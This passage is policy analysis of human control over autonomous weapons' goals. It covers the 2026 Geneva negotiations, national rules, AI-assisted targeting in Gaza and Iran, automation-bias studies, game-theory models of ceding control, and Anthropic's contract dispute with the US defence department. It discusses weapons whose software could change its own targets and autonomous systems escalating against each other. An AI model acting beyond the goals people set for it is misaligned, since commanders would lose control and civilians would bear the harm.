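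A second dispute over the same paragraph has more practical importance. Under the chair's wording, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from an attack's expected effects that it would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy the paragraph by making this determination in good faith before launch, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway made the related point that the duty of constant care in attacks can require people to reassess when circumstances change, so a decision before activation won't always be enough.

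Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this was impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland said that every weapon has a point beyond which nobody can abort the attack. Norway, which supported a version of the Irish text, denied that this wording required constant control. It said that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon then.

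Norway's version is the most useful of these for goals because it would distinguish between a missile that flies for thirty seconds and a munition that searches for two hours. If the cancelled crossing changed the balance between military advantage and expected civilian harm, the commander would need a way to act on the new judgment. The chair's version might require only that the commander judged correctly at launch. But even Norway's version deals with legal compliance. If no civilians are nearby, destroying four military vehicles for a cancelled crossing may be lawful, and Norway's version then wouldn't require the commander to stop the munition.

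The International Committee of the Red Cross took a middle position, telling the meeting that international humanitarian law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. It insisted that the listed measures were a minimum for every autonomous weapon, while Israel and Australia regarded them as tools to use where the situation calls for them.

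The adopted report appears to use the inverted phrase. On the final Friday, Türkiye's delegate mentioned the text's references to "control and human judgment", and in den Bosch later described the report in similar terms.

### Other safeguards that disappeared

Hankyoreh 21 lists further deletions from the June draft, several of which would have limited how a weapon's goals can change:

- The draft limited the number of attacks a weapon may carry out autonomously. For the munition, this is the cap of four strikes. Norway had argued that requiring fresh permission after a set number of attacks keeps results in line with command intent. Denmark welcomed the deletion, and even Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered the point.
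- The draft called for a review of later changes that affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Ukraine had defended this as an important safeguard, because the first part of the paragraph covered only new weapons.
- The draft required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's operation sufficiently. None of these terms remains in the final report.

The last deletion followed a dispute about what the words meant. Russia, India and Israel said terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then supplied definitions, under which traceability means recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed, but said nobody was asking for it.

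If the munition struck a fuel lorry, traceability in that sense would let investigators find out from its records whether the recognition program had changed in flight or had been wrong from the start. Without such records, a rule against unauthorised changes would be hard to enforce.

The negotiators also dropped the ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, not advance knowledge of a weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another paragraph already allowed only lawful uses. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the draft without objection. Indiscriminate attacks remain unlawful without it, but the draft no longer contains a plain statement that would have applied to a weapon whose learning made its effects unpredictable.

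The report still describes the weapons it covers broadly. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that a weapon is covered if it "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating it. The chair recorded the understanding that coverage depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. The munition would apparently be covered even on a flight where an operator approves every strike, because it can also attack alone. The chair also recorded that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have picked out, such as a particular formation. A type of vehicle within a mapped area doesn't count, much as under the American definitions.

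### The Review Conference

The report creates no new law. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the group had recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. All 128 states in the convention had accepted the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but they agreed much less about its purpose. Türkiye said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't fully reflect the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating such an instrument.

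Support for negotiations had grown. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. During the Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

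The convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot force a decision. The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

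The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. In September, Russia had called human control an important element in complying with that law, but said that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. Under that position, one army could require a person to approve any new target type while another let its software choose new types, and both could say they exercised human control.

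Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Austria had warned at the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument, and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward.

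Both judgements have some basis. The group now has a mandate to draft an instrument, whereas before it could only formulate elements of one. But a binding clause on mission parameters would still need the agreement of Israel, China and the United States, which all objected to a non-binding clause.

### National rules and positions

France and China have both tried to separate the weapons they would reject from those they would use, partly by whether a machine can change its own task.

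France has been concerned with what it calls fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning weapons that act outside any human chain of command by setting their own objectives, or by changing their initial programme or mission framework without human validation. This is the national position closest to a rule about goal-setting. It would rule out software that received the order "open the valley", chose its own targets and launched strikes without anyone's approval. It would permit an ordinary munition if people had set its purpose, target type and limits, even if nobody approved the individual strikes.

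China's 2018 position paper for the expert group listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, the absence of human intervention throughout the task, the impossibility of terminating the weapon, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution", meaning that the machine learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. The last characteristic directly addresses self-modification, but if a weapon must have all five, the definition excludes almost every weapon an army would want. A munition that drifted towards attacking fuel lorries would have evolved in this sense, but it could fall outside the definition because it stops after two hours. China's objection to the 2026 clause on parameters was consistent with this narrow approach.

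The United States has the most detailed published rules of the three. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre's annotated copy (2023) shows that the directive covers every stage from design to use and includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

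The directive doesn't prohibit a weapon from learning or changing its parameters, but after the weapon has passed its initial operational tests, further changes require new verification and testing to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. This requirement is practical for updates that engineers install at a base but not for learning in flight, because the weapon may attack before anyone can test its changed software. In practice, the requirement should therefore discourage such learning. Under the directive's limits on time and area, a munition authorized to operate for two hours would have to stop or ask for more input when that time ran out, unless someone had allowed it a third hour.

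These requirements are policy, so the department can revise them without asking any other country. It doesn't appear to have published the update the White House ordered in June, so the 2023 directive is still the best available guide to the department's requirements.

### What each would forbid

The table shows what each text or position would mean, on a fairly literal reading, if the munition changed in one of three ways or the reason for its mission disappeared.

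| Text or position | It extends its search to three hours | It learns to attack fuel lorries | It switches to a command post | Headquarters cancels the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Needs human intervention if the change is significant | Probably the same | Needs human intervention | Clause doesn't apply |
| June 2026 draft | Needs human authorisation if the change is substantial | Needs human authorisation | Needs human authorisation | Clause doesn't apply |
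| Israel's amendment | Allowed if lawful | Forbidden if the lorries are civilian | Allowed if lawful | Clause doesn't apply |
| American proposals of 1 September | No specific ban | No specific ban, but people must limit expected civilian harm | No specific ban | Deactivate it if feasible |
| France's position | Rejected without human validation | Rejected if learning counts as changing its programme | Rejected without human validation | No specific rule |
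| China's 2018 definition | Outside the definition | Probably outside it | Probably outside it | No specific rule |
| Directive 3000.09 | Must stop or seek input unless the commander allowed for it | Changed software needs new tests | Conflicts with commander's intent | No specific rule for a lapsed purpose |

Most of these texts deal with changes inside the machine, and the June draft does so best. Only the American proposal directly addresses changes in the world that leave the machine's instructions out of date. The two would work well together, because the June draft would stop the munition from replacing the commander's goal, and the American proposal would require the army to end that goal, where feasible, once it no longer applied.

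The drafters who meet in 2027 would also need to deal with small changes that add up. A clause under which each change is judged material or not on its own could miss a long series of minor ones. The drafters could instead require a comparison between the weapon's present behaviour and that of the version people last approved. For the munition, that would mean comparing its present false-alarm rate with the 0.1% in the original tests, however many small changes had been made since.

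## Does the pace of operations take goal-setting away from people?

The clauses diplomats argued over in Geneva assume that somebody has the time, radio link and information to authorise what a weapon does. Sceptics doubt that people will have any of these in war. Targets appear and vanish within minutes, jamming cuts operators off from their weapons, and sensors record far more than anyone can watch. An army under these pressures may keep a person in the process, but that person will approve whatever the software proposes.

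In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz takes the objection further, arguing that the operator of such a weapon is part of a network of sensors, software and screens, rather than a separate user as with a rifle, and that this network shapes what the operator notices and which options come to mind. ATLAS, a US Army targeting aid for ground vehicles, shows the crew a list of "objects of interest" and leaves them to judge whether any are hostile. The crew can reject everything on the list but has little reason to think about what is missing from it. If Schwarz is right, more time before the final decision won't help much, because the software has already narrowed the choice.

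### Where the pressure comes from

Sometimes the enemy sets the pace, as when an incoming rocket leaves only seconds to respond, and no rule can change that. But in a bombing campaign, the attacker largely chooses how many targets to strike each day, and that number has risen steeply. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (Airwars, 2026) compared figures that the attacking forces had announced. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the total that the White House later gave for the first 38 days in Iran.

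| Campaign | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | Just over 3,000 | About 17 |
| United States in Yemen, 52 days in 2025 | More than 1,000 | About 20 |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days in June 2025 | 900 | 75 |
| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days in 2023 | 11,000 | About 480 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, first four days in 2026 | About 4,000 (Airwars' estimate) | About 1,000 |
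| United States in Iran, first 38 days in 2026 | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

Armed forces decide for themselves what counts as one target, so the comparison is rough, but counting methods alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

Whether people can keep up depends on the number of reviewers. If R reviewers each work h hours a day and together review N targets in that day, each target gets 60Rh/N minutes of one person's attention. Twenty reviewers on twelve-hour shifts with 1,000 targets have about 14 minutes for each, or seven if two people must check every target. With 2,000 reviewers, each target would get 24 hours of reviewer time.

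I chose those staff numbers for a reason.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that drew on more than 2,000 people. They used Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Many of the 2,000 surely did work other than judging targets, so the attention given to each target may not have fallen a hundredfold. Still, the corps used the gain to reduce staff, when it could have kept more people and spent longer on each target.

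A jammer drowns out the frequencies a drone uses, so the operator loses the video, the controls or both. The link often fails near the end of the flight, because a small drone drops out of the operator's line of sight as it descends and the enemy tends to put jammers near whatever it wants to protect. If a person must approve each attack, the enemy can prevent attacks by cutting the link. This creates pressure to drop the approval requirement for weapons in flight, but it doesn't affect how a headquarters chooses the next day's targets.

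The volume of data, by contrast, is mostly a problem for headquarters. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. In 2024, the Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. People or software have to filter all this data, and whatever they leave out will rarely be checked again. But before Maven, some drone footage went unwatched, so the alternative to a software filter was often no review at all.

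### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, the tendency to reject advice that deserves trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) illustrates automation bias with two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths, partly because the automatic identification was faulty and partly because crews habitually left the automatic settings on. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

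Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The task was to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy:

1. Participants practised on five pictures and learned after each whether they were right.
2. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each.
3. After most answers, they received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.
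4. Participants kept their answer or changed it.

People changed their first answer 23% of the time after receiving random advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so if hardly anyone changed an answer that the advice confirmed, people changed their answer nearly half the time when the advice contradicted it.

Knowledge of AI made a modest difference. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated switching rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners. People who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Half the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake, and these rates measure reliance on advice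 more directly than bias.

The 2026 study comes closer to measuring bias in soldiers. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. A statistical model estimated the rates at 8.3% and 18.2% when only trials with wrong advice were counted. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been well tested than to whether it was a machine.

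Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to algorithms. The cadets' total of 516 trials is very close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The total therefore seems to include trials in which cadets had nothing to change because their first answer was correct and matched the AI's.

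Training may explain why cadets did better, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the study can't establish this. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and were better at recognising the aircraft during practice, although the model adjusts for practice scores.

For target approval, the order of events matters more than any of this. Participants in both studies committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees a yellow box around an object that the software has already labelled. That may well make it harder to form an independent view, in which case the experiments understate the problem. Neither study tested whether people notice what a machine has missed. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its quality varied, so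 improving the software could make its reviewers less watchful.

Together, the experiments are evidence against the claim that people accept whatever a machine proposes. But they give little reassurance that someone in the tenth hour of a shift, checking the four-hundredth item on a list, would still question the machine's proposals.

### Ukraine: finishing an attack without a link

Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's drones heavily, and both have fitted some drones with software for the last stretch of the flight. The operator finds a vehicle on the video feed and marks it. The software then follows that part of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link to the operator fails.

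This software controls only one level of goal, the manoeuvre. A person has chosen the target vehicle, much as a fighter pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and leaves the guidance to the missile. The operator does lose the chance to call off the attack, but a drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the loss is small provided the software doesn't switch from the marked vehicle to something beside it.

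Russia's V2U drone may go further. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and select targets by itself. If so, the machine would control each attack, and people would set only the area and the target profile. This description comes from Russia's enemy, and no reliable count of such attacks appears to be public.

Jamming has not made human choice of targets obsolete, even in Ukraine, where it is heavy. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Both armies also fly drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect, though the cables add weight and limit range. As long as people recognise hidden vehicles better than software does, commanders have a military reason to leave the choice of targets to them. That reason will weaken as the software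 improves.

### Gaza: a target list that doesn't run out

In Gaza, Israel used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets. Lavender drew on large databases of suspected combatants. The programs therefore influenced the target list, a level of decision above individual attacks but below the overall mission. People still set the aims of the campaign, the rules on acceptable harm and the standard of evidence, and they ordered the strikes.

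The number of targets in Gaza is well documented because the Israeli military announced it, but no figure for the time people spent reviewing each target is reliable enough to support an argument. According to Airwars, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an operator reviewed the Gospel's choices only very quickly before a strike. Early reports about Lavender put the review time at seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think that claim is probably wrong. They say Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

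The dispute matters because each version identifies a different failure. If operators had only seconds, the pace made their approval meaningless. If commanders had set a low standard of evidence, people controlled that goal and chose badly. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 people and its stated confidence is accurate. A threshold at which 95% of recommendations are correct produces 50 wrong names, and one at which 90% are correct produces 100. A commander can choose the threshold once, slowly, before any strike, and that choice may lead to more deaths than hurried reviewing does.

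+972 also found that in earlier operations, going through 100 to 200 targets a day left the Israeli air force with none of military value. Running out of targets forces someone to ask whether more bombing would achieve anything. When software keeps refilling the list, nobody has to ask, and a campaign can continue without anyone deciding again that it should.

### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

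The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Three weeks later, the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, this scale and pace were new, more than the use of AI itself.

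Maven marks possible targets in images, then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike them. A user chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen. Klare writes that adding Anthropic's language model Claude also lets commanders generate target lists by category, rank them by strategic importance, and get new lists within minutes of the damage reports. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reports that it "does not directly create targets" and instead helps identify points of interest. The narrower description is safer because Maven's other programs also detect and label objects.

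In the Iran war, software ranked targets and drafted courses of action, which are tasks well above the level of a single attack. People set the war's aims and ordered the strikes. Officers are supposed to review every target beforehand, but the time they spent on this in Iran does not appear to be public. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality", though this warning is not evidence that it did.

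Careful review was needed. Air Force Times reported that, according to Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has improved a great deal since then, so the gap may be smaller now. Volume is a problem even for an excellent system. If review let through only one wrong target per thousand, 13 of 13,000 targets would be wrong.

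### Can people set the goals beforehand?

Defenders of human control argue persuasively that speed limits the time for decisions about individual attacks, but that people can still settle the purpose, types of target, area and limits days earlier and at their own pace. For example, a government can decide which towns an air-defence battery protects well before the battery has to respond to incoming rockets. Similarly, if a drone loses its link after an operator has marked a vehicle, a person has already chosen the target.

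The reply is weaker when a machine proposes the list or the plan. If new ranked targets arrive within minutes of the last damage report, time pressure affects decisions about the mission as well as the individual strike. An officer who approves the top forty items has authorised those goals without forming them. To form them, someone would have to know why these forty outrank the rest, which criteria determine importance in the ranking, and which options were left out. The commander who didn't know about the munition's nearest-first rule was in the same position with only six vehicles to consider.

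On the first morning of the war, an American missile attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, most of them children. The site had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said the base would have been a "deliberate target". Staff select such targets in advance from intelligence and satellite images, so people should have had time to consider this one.

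The US military had years to correct its intelligence on the Minab school site. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reported by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the software that staff used to develop targets.

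The role of AI is still disputed:

- In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people.
- In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review had named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated images and staff cuts, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline claims more than the article under it.
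- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). On 23 October the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished.

These accounts are compatible. Software can recommend a site because a database wrongly lists it as military, and people can then accept the recommendation without checking. Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause. Overreliance on AI is plausible, but the public evidence for it is second-hand.

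Whatever AI contributed, the Minab case weakens the assumption that somebody has thought about the goals set in advance. Preparation time helps only if people spend it on checking, and a plan to hit 1,000 targets in a day needs 1,000 up-to-date files before it starts. A fast pace of operations can therefore reduce human scrutiny during planning as well as during the strikes themselves. The case also complicates the complaint about data, because a system that had connected the analyst's note to the target file might have saved the school. Better data fusion would have strengthened human control here.

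No one has publicly answered for the choice of target. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Yet four months after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released findings.

### What slower decisions cost

Armies can regain time and contact, but there is a trade-off. The table estimates it for the loitering munition, which has four charges and a search area of 100 square kilometres containing six matching vehicles. The estimate assumes that the vehicles are spread evenly, that each moves away every half hour, and that jamming breaks the link before 60% of attacks. All these figures are invented.

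| Remedy | What people gain | What the army pays |
|---|---|---|
| Search a quarter of the square | A recent picture of the area is easier to get and to keep current | One flight finds 1.5 vehicles on average, and covering the square takes four flights |
| Allow two strikes per authorisation | Somebody must reconsider the mission halfway through | A pause in which vehicles can hide or move |
| Take ten minutes to review each target | Time to check the surroundings and the purpose | One vehicle in three has moved before the strike |
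| Stop when contact is lost | No attack on an outdated order | 2.5 times as many attempted attacks for the same number of strikes |

The last figure is 1 divided by 0.4, because 40% of attacks keep their link. Needing more attacks would be a serious problem for an army short of munitions, and for the soldiers whom the air-defence vehicles' side is attacking in the meantime. Armies can reduce the number of attacks needed with fibre-optic cable, or with a rule that lets a drone finish an attack on a vehicle that an operator has already marked but forbids it to look for another. That rule gives up very little control, since a person picked the target seconds before.

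A vehicle may move while people review a strike, but a headquarters or a naval base will still be there after another day of checking. The exception is the start of a war, when an attacker wants to hit many sites at once before the enemy disperses or shoots back. But an attacker that chooses the date can check the files beforehand and drop any site whose intelligence is too old. If it planned to hit 1,000 targets on the first day and a fifth of the files failed, it would still have 800. Dropping the other 200 would be a military loss, though a modest one for sites that aircraft could strike later in the week.

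US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An AI check takes far less time than a human one and could find an old note that nobody has read. It adds protection only where its errors differ from those of the system it checks. If both rely on the same outdated map, both will misidentify a school as a naval facility, and an officer who sees matching results may be more confident than before.

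Commanders could also measure whether approval has become a formality. Staff could plant mistakes in practice lists, such as a clinic labelled as a depot, and count how many the reviewers catch at 50, 200 and 1,000 targets a day. Reviewers could also write down their own judgement on a sample before they see the machine's output, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. Both checks take staff hours, but a commander could use them to find the pace at which reviewers stop catching mistakes, then set the daily number of targets below it or bring in more reviewers.

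## Does competition wear human control away?

The competitive objection to human control is that if software can choose missions and targets faster than people can, a state that keeps people in charge of those choices may lose to one that doesn't. A headquarters that slows its strikes so that its reviewers can keep up may worry about an enemy that doesn't. Each state then gives up some control for fear that the other will, although both would prefer that neither did.

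A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent this competition. Two rival states each decide whether to keep human control over their weapons' goals or hand it to software. The scores below are invented. Higher scores are better, and the first state's score is listed first.

| | Second state retains | Second state cedes |
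|---|---|---|
| **First state retains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First state cedes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second state retains control, the first scores 4 by ceding and 3 by retaining. If the second state cedes, the first scores 2 by ceding and 1 by retaining. Ceding is better either way, which makes it the dominant strategy. The second state faces the same choice, so even if neither government is reckless, both cede control and score 2, when they could have scored 3 if both had retained it.

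### Commanders want weapons that do what they intend

The main reply is that a state also hurts itself by ceding control. Software that picks its own goals may waste munitions, ruin a commander's plan or attack its own side. Suppose these failures take 2 points from any state that cedes control.

| | Second state retains | Second state cedes |
|---|---|---|
| **First state retains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
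| **First state cedes** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Retaining control now dominates, because 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0, so both states keep control without a treaty. In the original table, ceding control was worth exactly one point more whatever the rival did, so the race stops only if the expected loss from failure is greater than one point.

Armed forces know well that a weapon given control over its targets can attack their own side. In the Second World War, Germany's acoustic torpedo could home in on the submarine that had fired it, so crews had orders to dive and keep silent after launch. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down US and British aircraft. Both weapons stayed in use after these problems were known. Armies often respond to such failures by finding procedures that make them rarer, which also makes ceding control less risky.

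Under this reply, some people are also better protected than others. An army feels the loss of its own soldiers at once, but it may give much less weight to civilians killed on the enemy's side. A government also acts on its estimate of the cost, so if its tests are poor, or if it is losing a war and desperate, it may cede control even though the true cost is above 1.

### Which game are states in?

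If competition is pushing states to give up control, we should expect them to loosen it when a rival does, give the rival as their reason, and field weapons they know to be unreliable. If keeping control is the better choice whatever rivals do, we should expect armies to keep strict testing and authorisation rules without a treaty, and to withdraw weapons that don't behave as intended even while a rival fields similar ones. The number of drones an army buys is weak evidence either way, because it can buy thousands and still set every mission itself. Records of who set the missions, and of tests that delayed a weapon, would be much better evidence, but armed forces rarely publish them.

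How states respond to proposed treaties is also informative. In both tables, a state loses nothing from a limit that binds everyone and that everyone can check. The limit would raise its score from 2 to 3 in the race, and in the other game it would keep control anyway. So when a major power rejects binding limits, the tables must be wrong about something. The state may expect to lead, in which case the outcome where both sides cede control is worth 3.5 to it and 0.5 to its rival. Or it may expect others to cheat, or fear that the rule would also forbid useful functions.

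In Geneva, the United States, Russia and Israel gave mostly legal and practical reasons for their objections. These reasons may be sincere, but a state that expected to win the arms race could give the same ones.

American policy gives mixed evidence on whether competition wears human control away. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported on 30 September that defence secretary Pete Hegseth planned a twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that run American operations. Each of the armed services will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Two months after the announcement, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,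 2026). The new command shows that the Pentagon considers these weapons important, but it reveals little about who will set their goals.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is better evidence of a race. He wrote in it that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. In the game's terms, this is an official estimate that the cost of failure is below 1. But Directive 3000.09 still requires senior approval and realistic testing for most new autonomous weapons, even though no treaty obliges the United States to have such a rule.

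China's Communist Party called for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces in its October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan. A month earlier, the army had paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines through Beijing. But writers in the army's newspaper have argued that AI should assist commanders, not replace them. The party also has a strong reason to keep control, since it insists on absolute command of the armed forces and would gain little from software outside anyone's command.

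Russia announced a separate branch for unmanned systems in November 2025, more than a year after Ukraine had created one. Russia appears to have copied Ukraine, although this was a change in organisation. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U drone, Russia has also let software choose individual targets.

All three powers are clearly racing to field autonomous weapons, but there is much less evidence that they are racing to let those weapons set their own missions. Even in Ukraine, under heavy jamming, people still choose most targets. They recognise hidden vehicles better than software does, so ceding control would be a serious disadvantage for now.

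### When two systems react to each other

One danger exists only when both sides cede control, and neither table includes it. Suppose two hostile navies each send out an uncrewed patrol boat. One boat turns on its targeting radar as a precaution. The other boat's software treats this as preparation for an attack and moves the boat into a firing position, which the first boat's software treats as a threat. Within a minute the boats are shooting at each other, even though both programs have followed their rules correctly.

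Financial markets have had accidents of this kind. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones down almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre, who has warned of a "flash war", points out that nobody could halt fighting between enemies in the same way.

If escalation took a further 1.5 points from each state whenever both ceded control, the bottom-right cell of the original table would fall from 2 each to 0.5 each. A state would then do better to retain control if its rival ceded it (1 against 0.5), but would still do better to cede control if its rival retained it (4 against 3). Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The risk of escalation can make a government careful, but it can also tempt a government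 to announce that its weapons will respond automatically, so that the other side has to back down.

No public record appears to exist of two autonomous weapons escalating a real conflict, so the size of this cost is a guess.

### A supplier says no

Companies that sell AI to armed forces face a similar choice. A supplier that restricts what its software may do can lose the contract to one that doesn't. The reply about failures is weaker here, because soldiers and civilians suffer most of the harm when the software fails, while the supplier may suffer only embarrassment. The customer can also punish a supplier that keeps its restrictions, as the US defence department tried to do to Anthropic in 2026.

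American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The department's terms of use always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a use. The department didn't regard the limits as a security risk. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

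That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* (2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", and that the department had turned down an offer of joint research to make such weapons more reliable. His objection was therefore to using today's software and left room for later systems.

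The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

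Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

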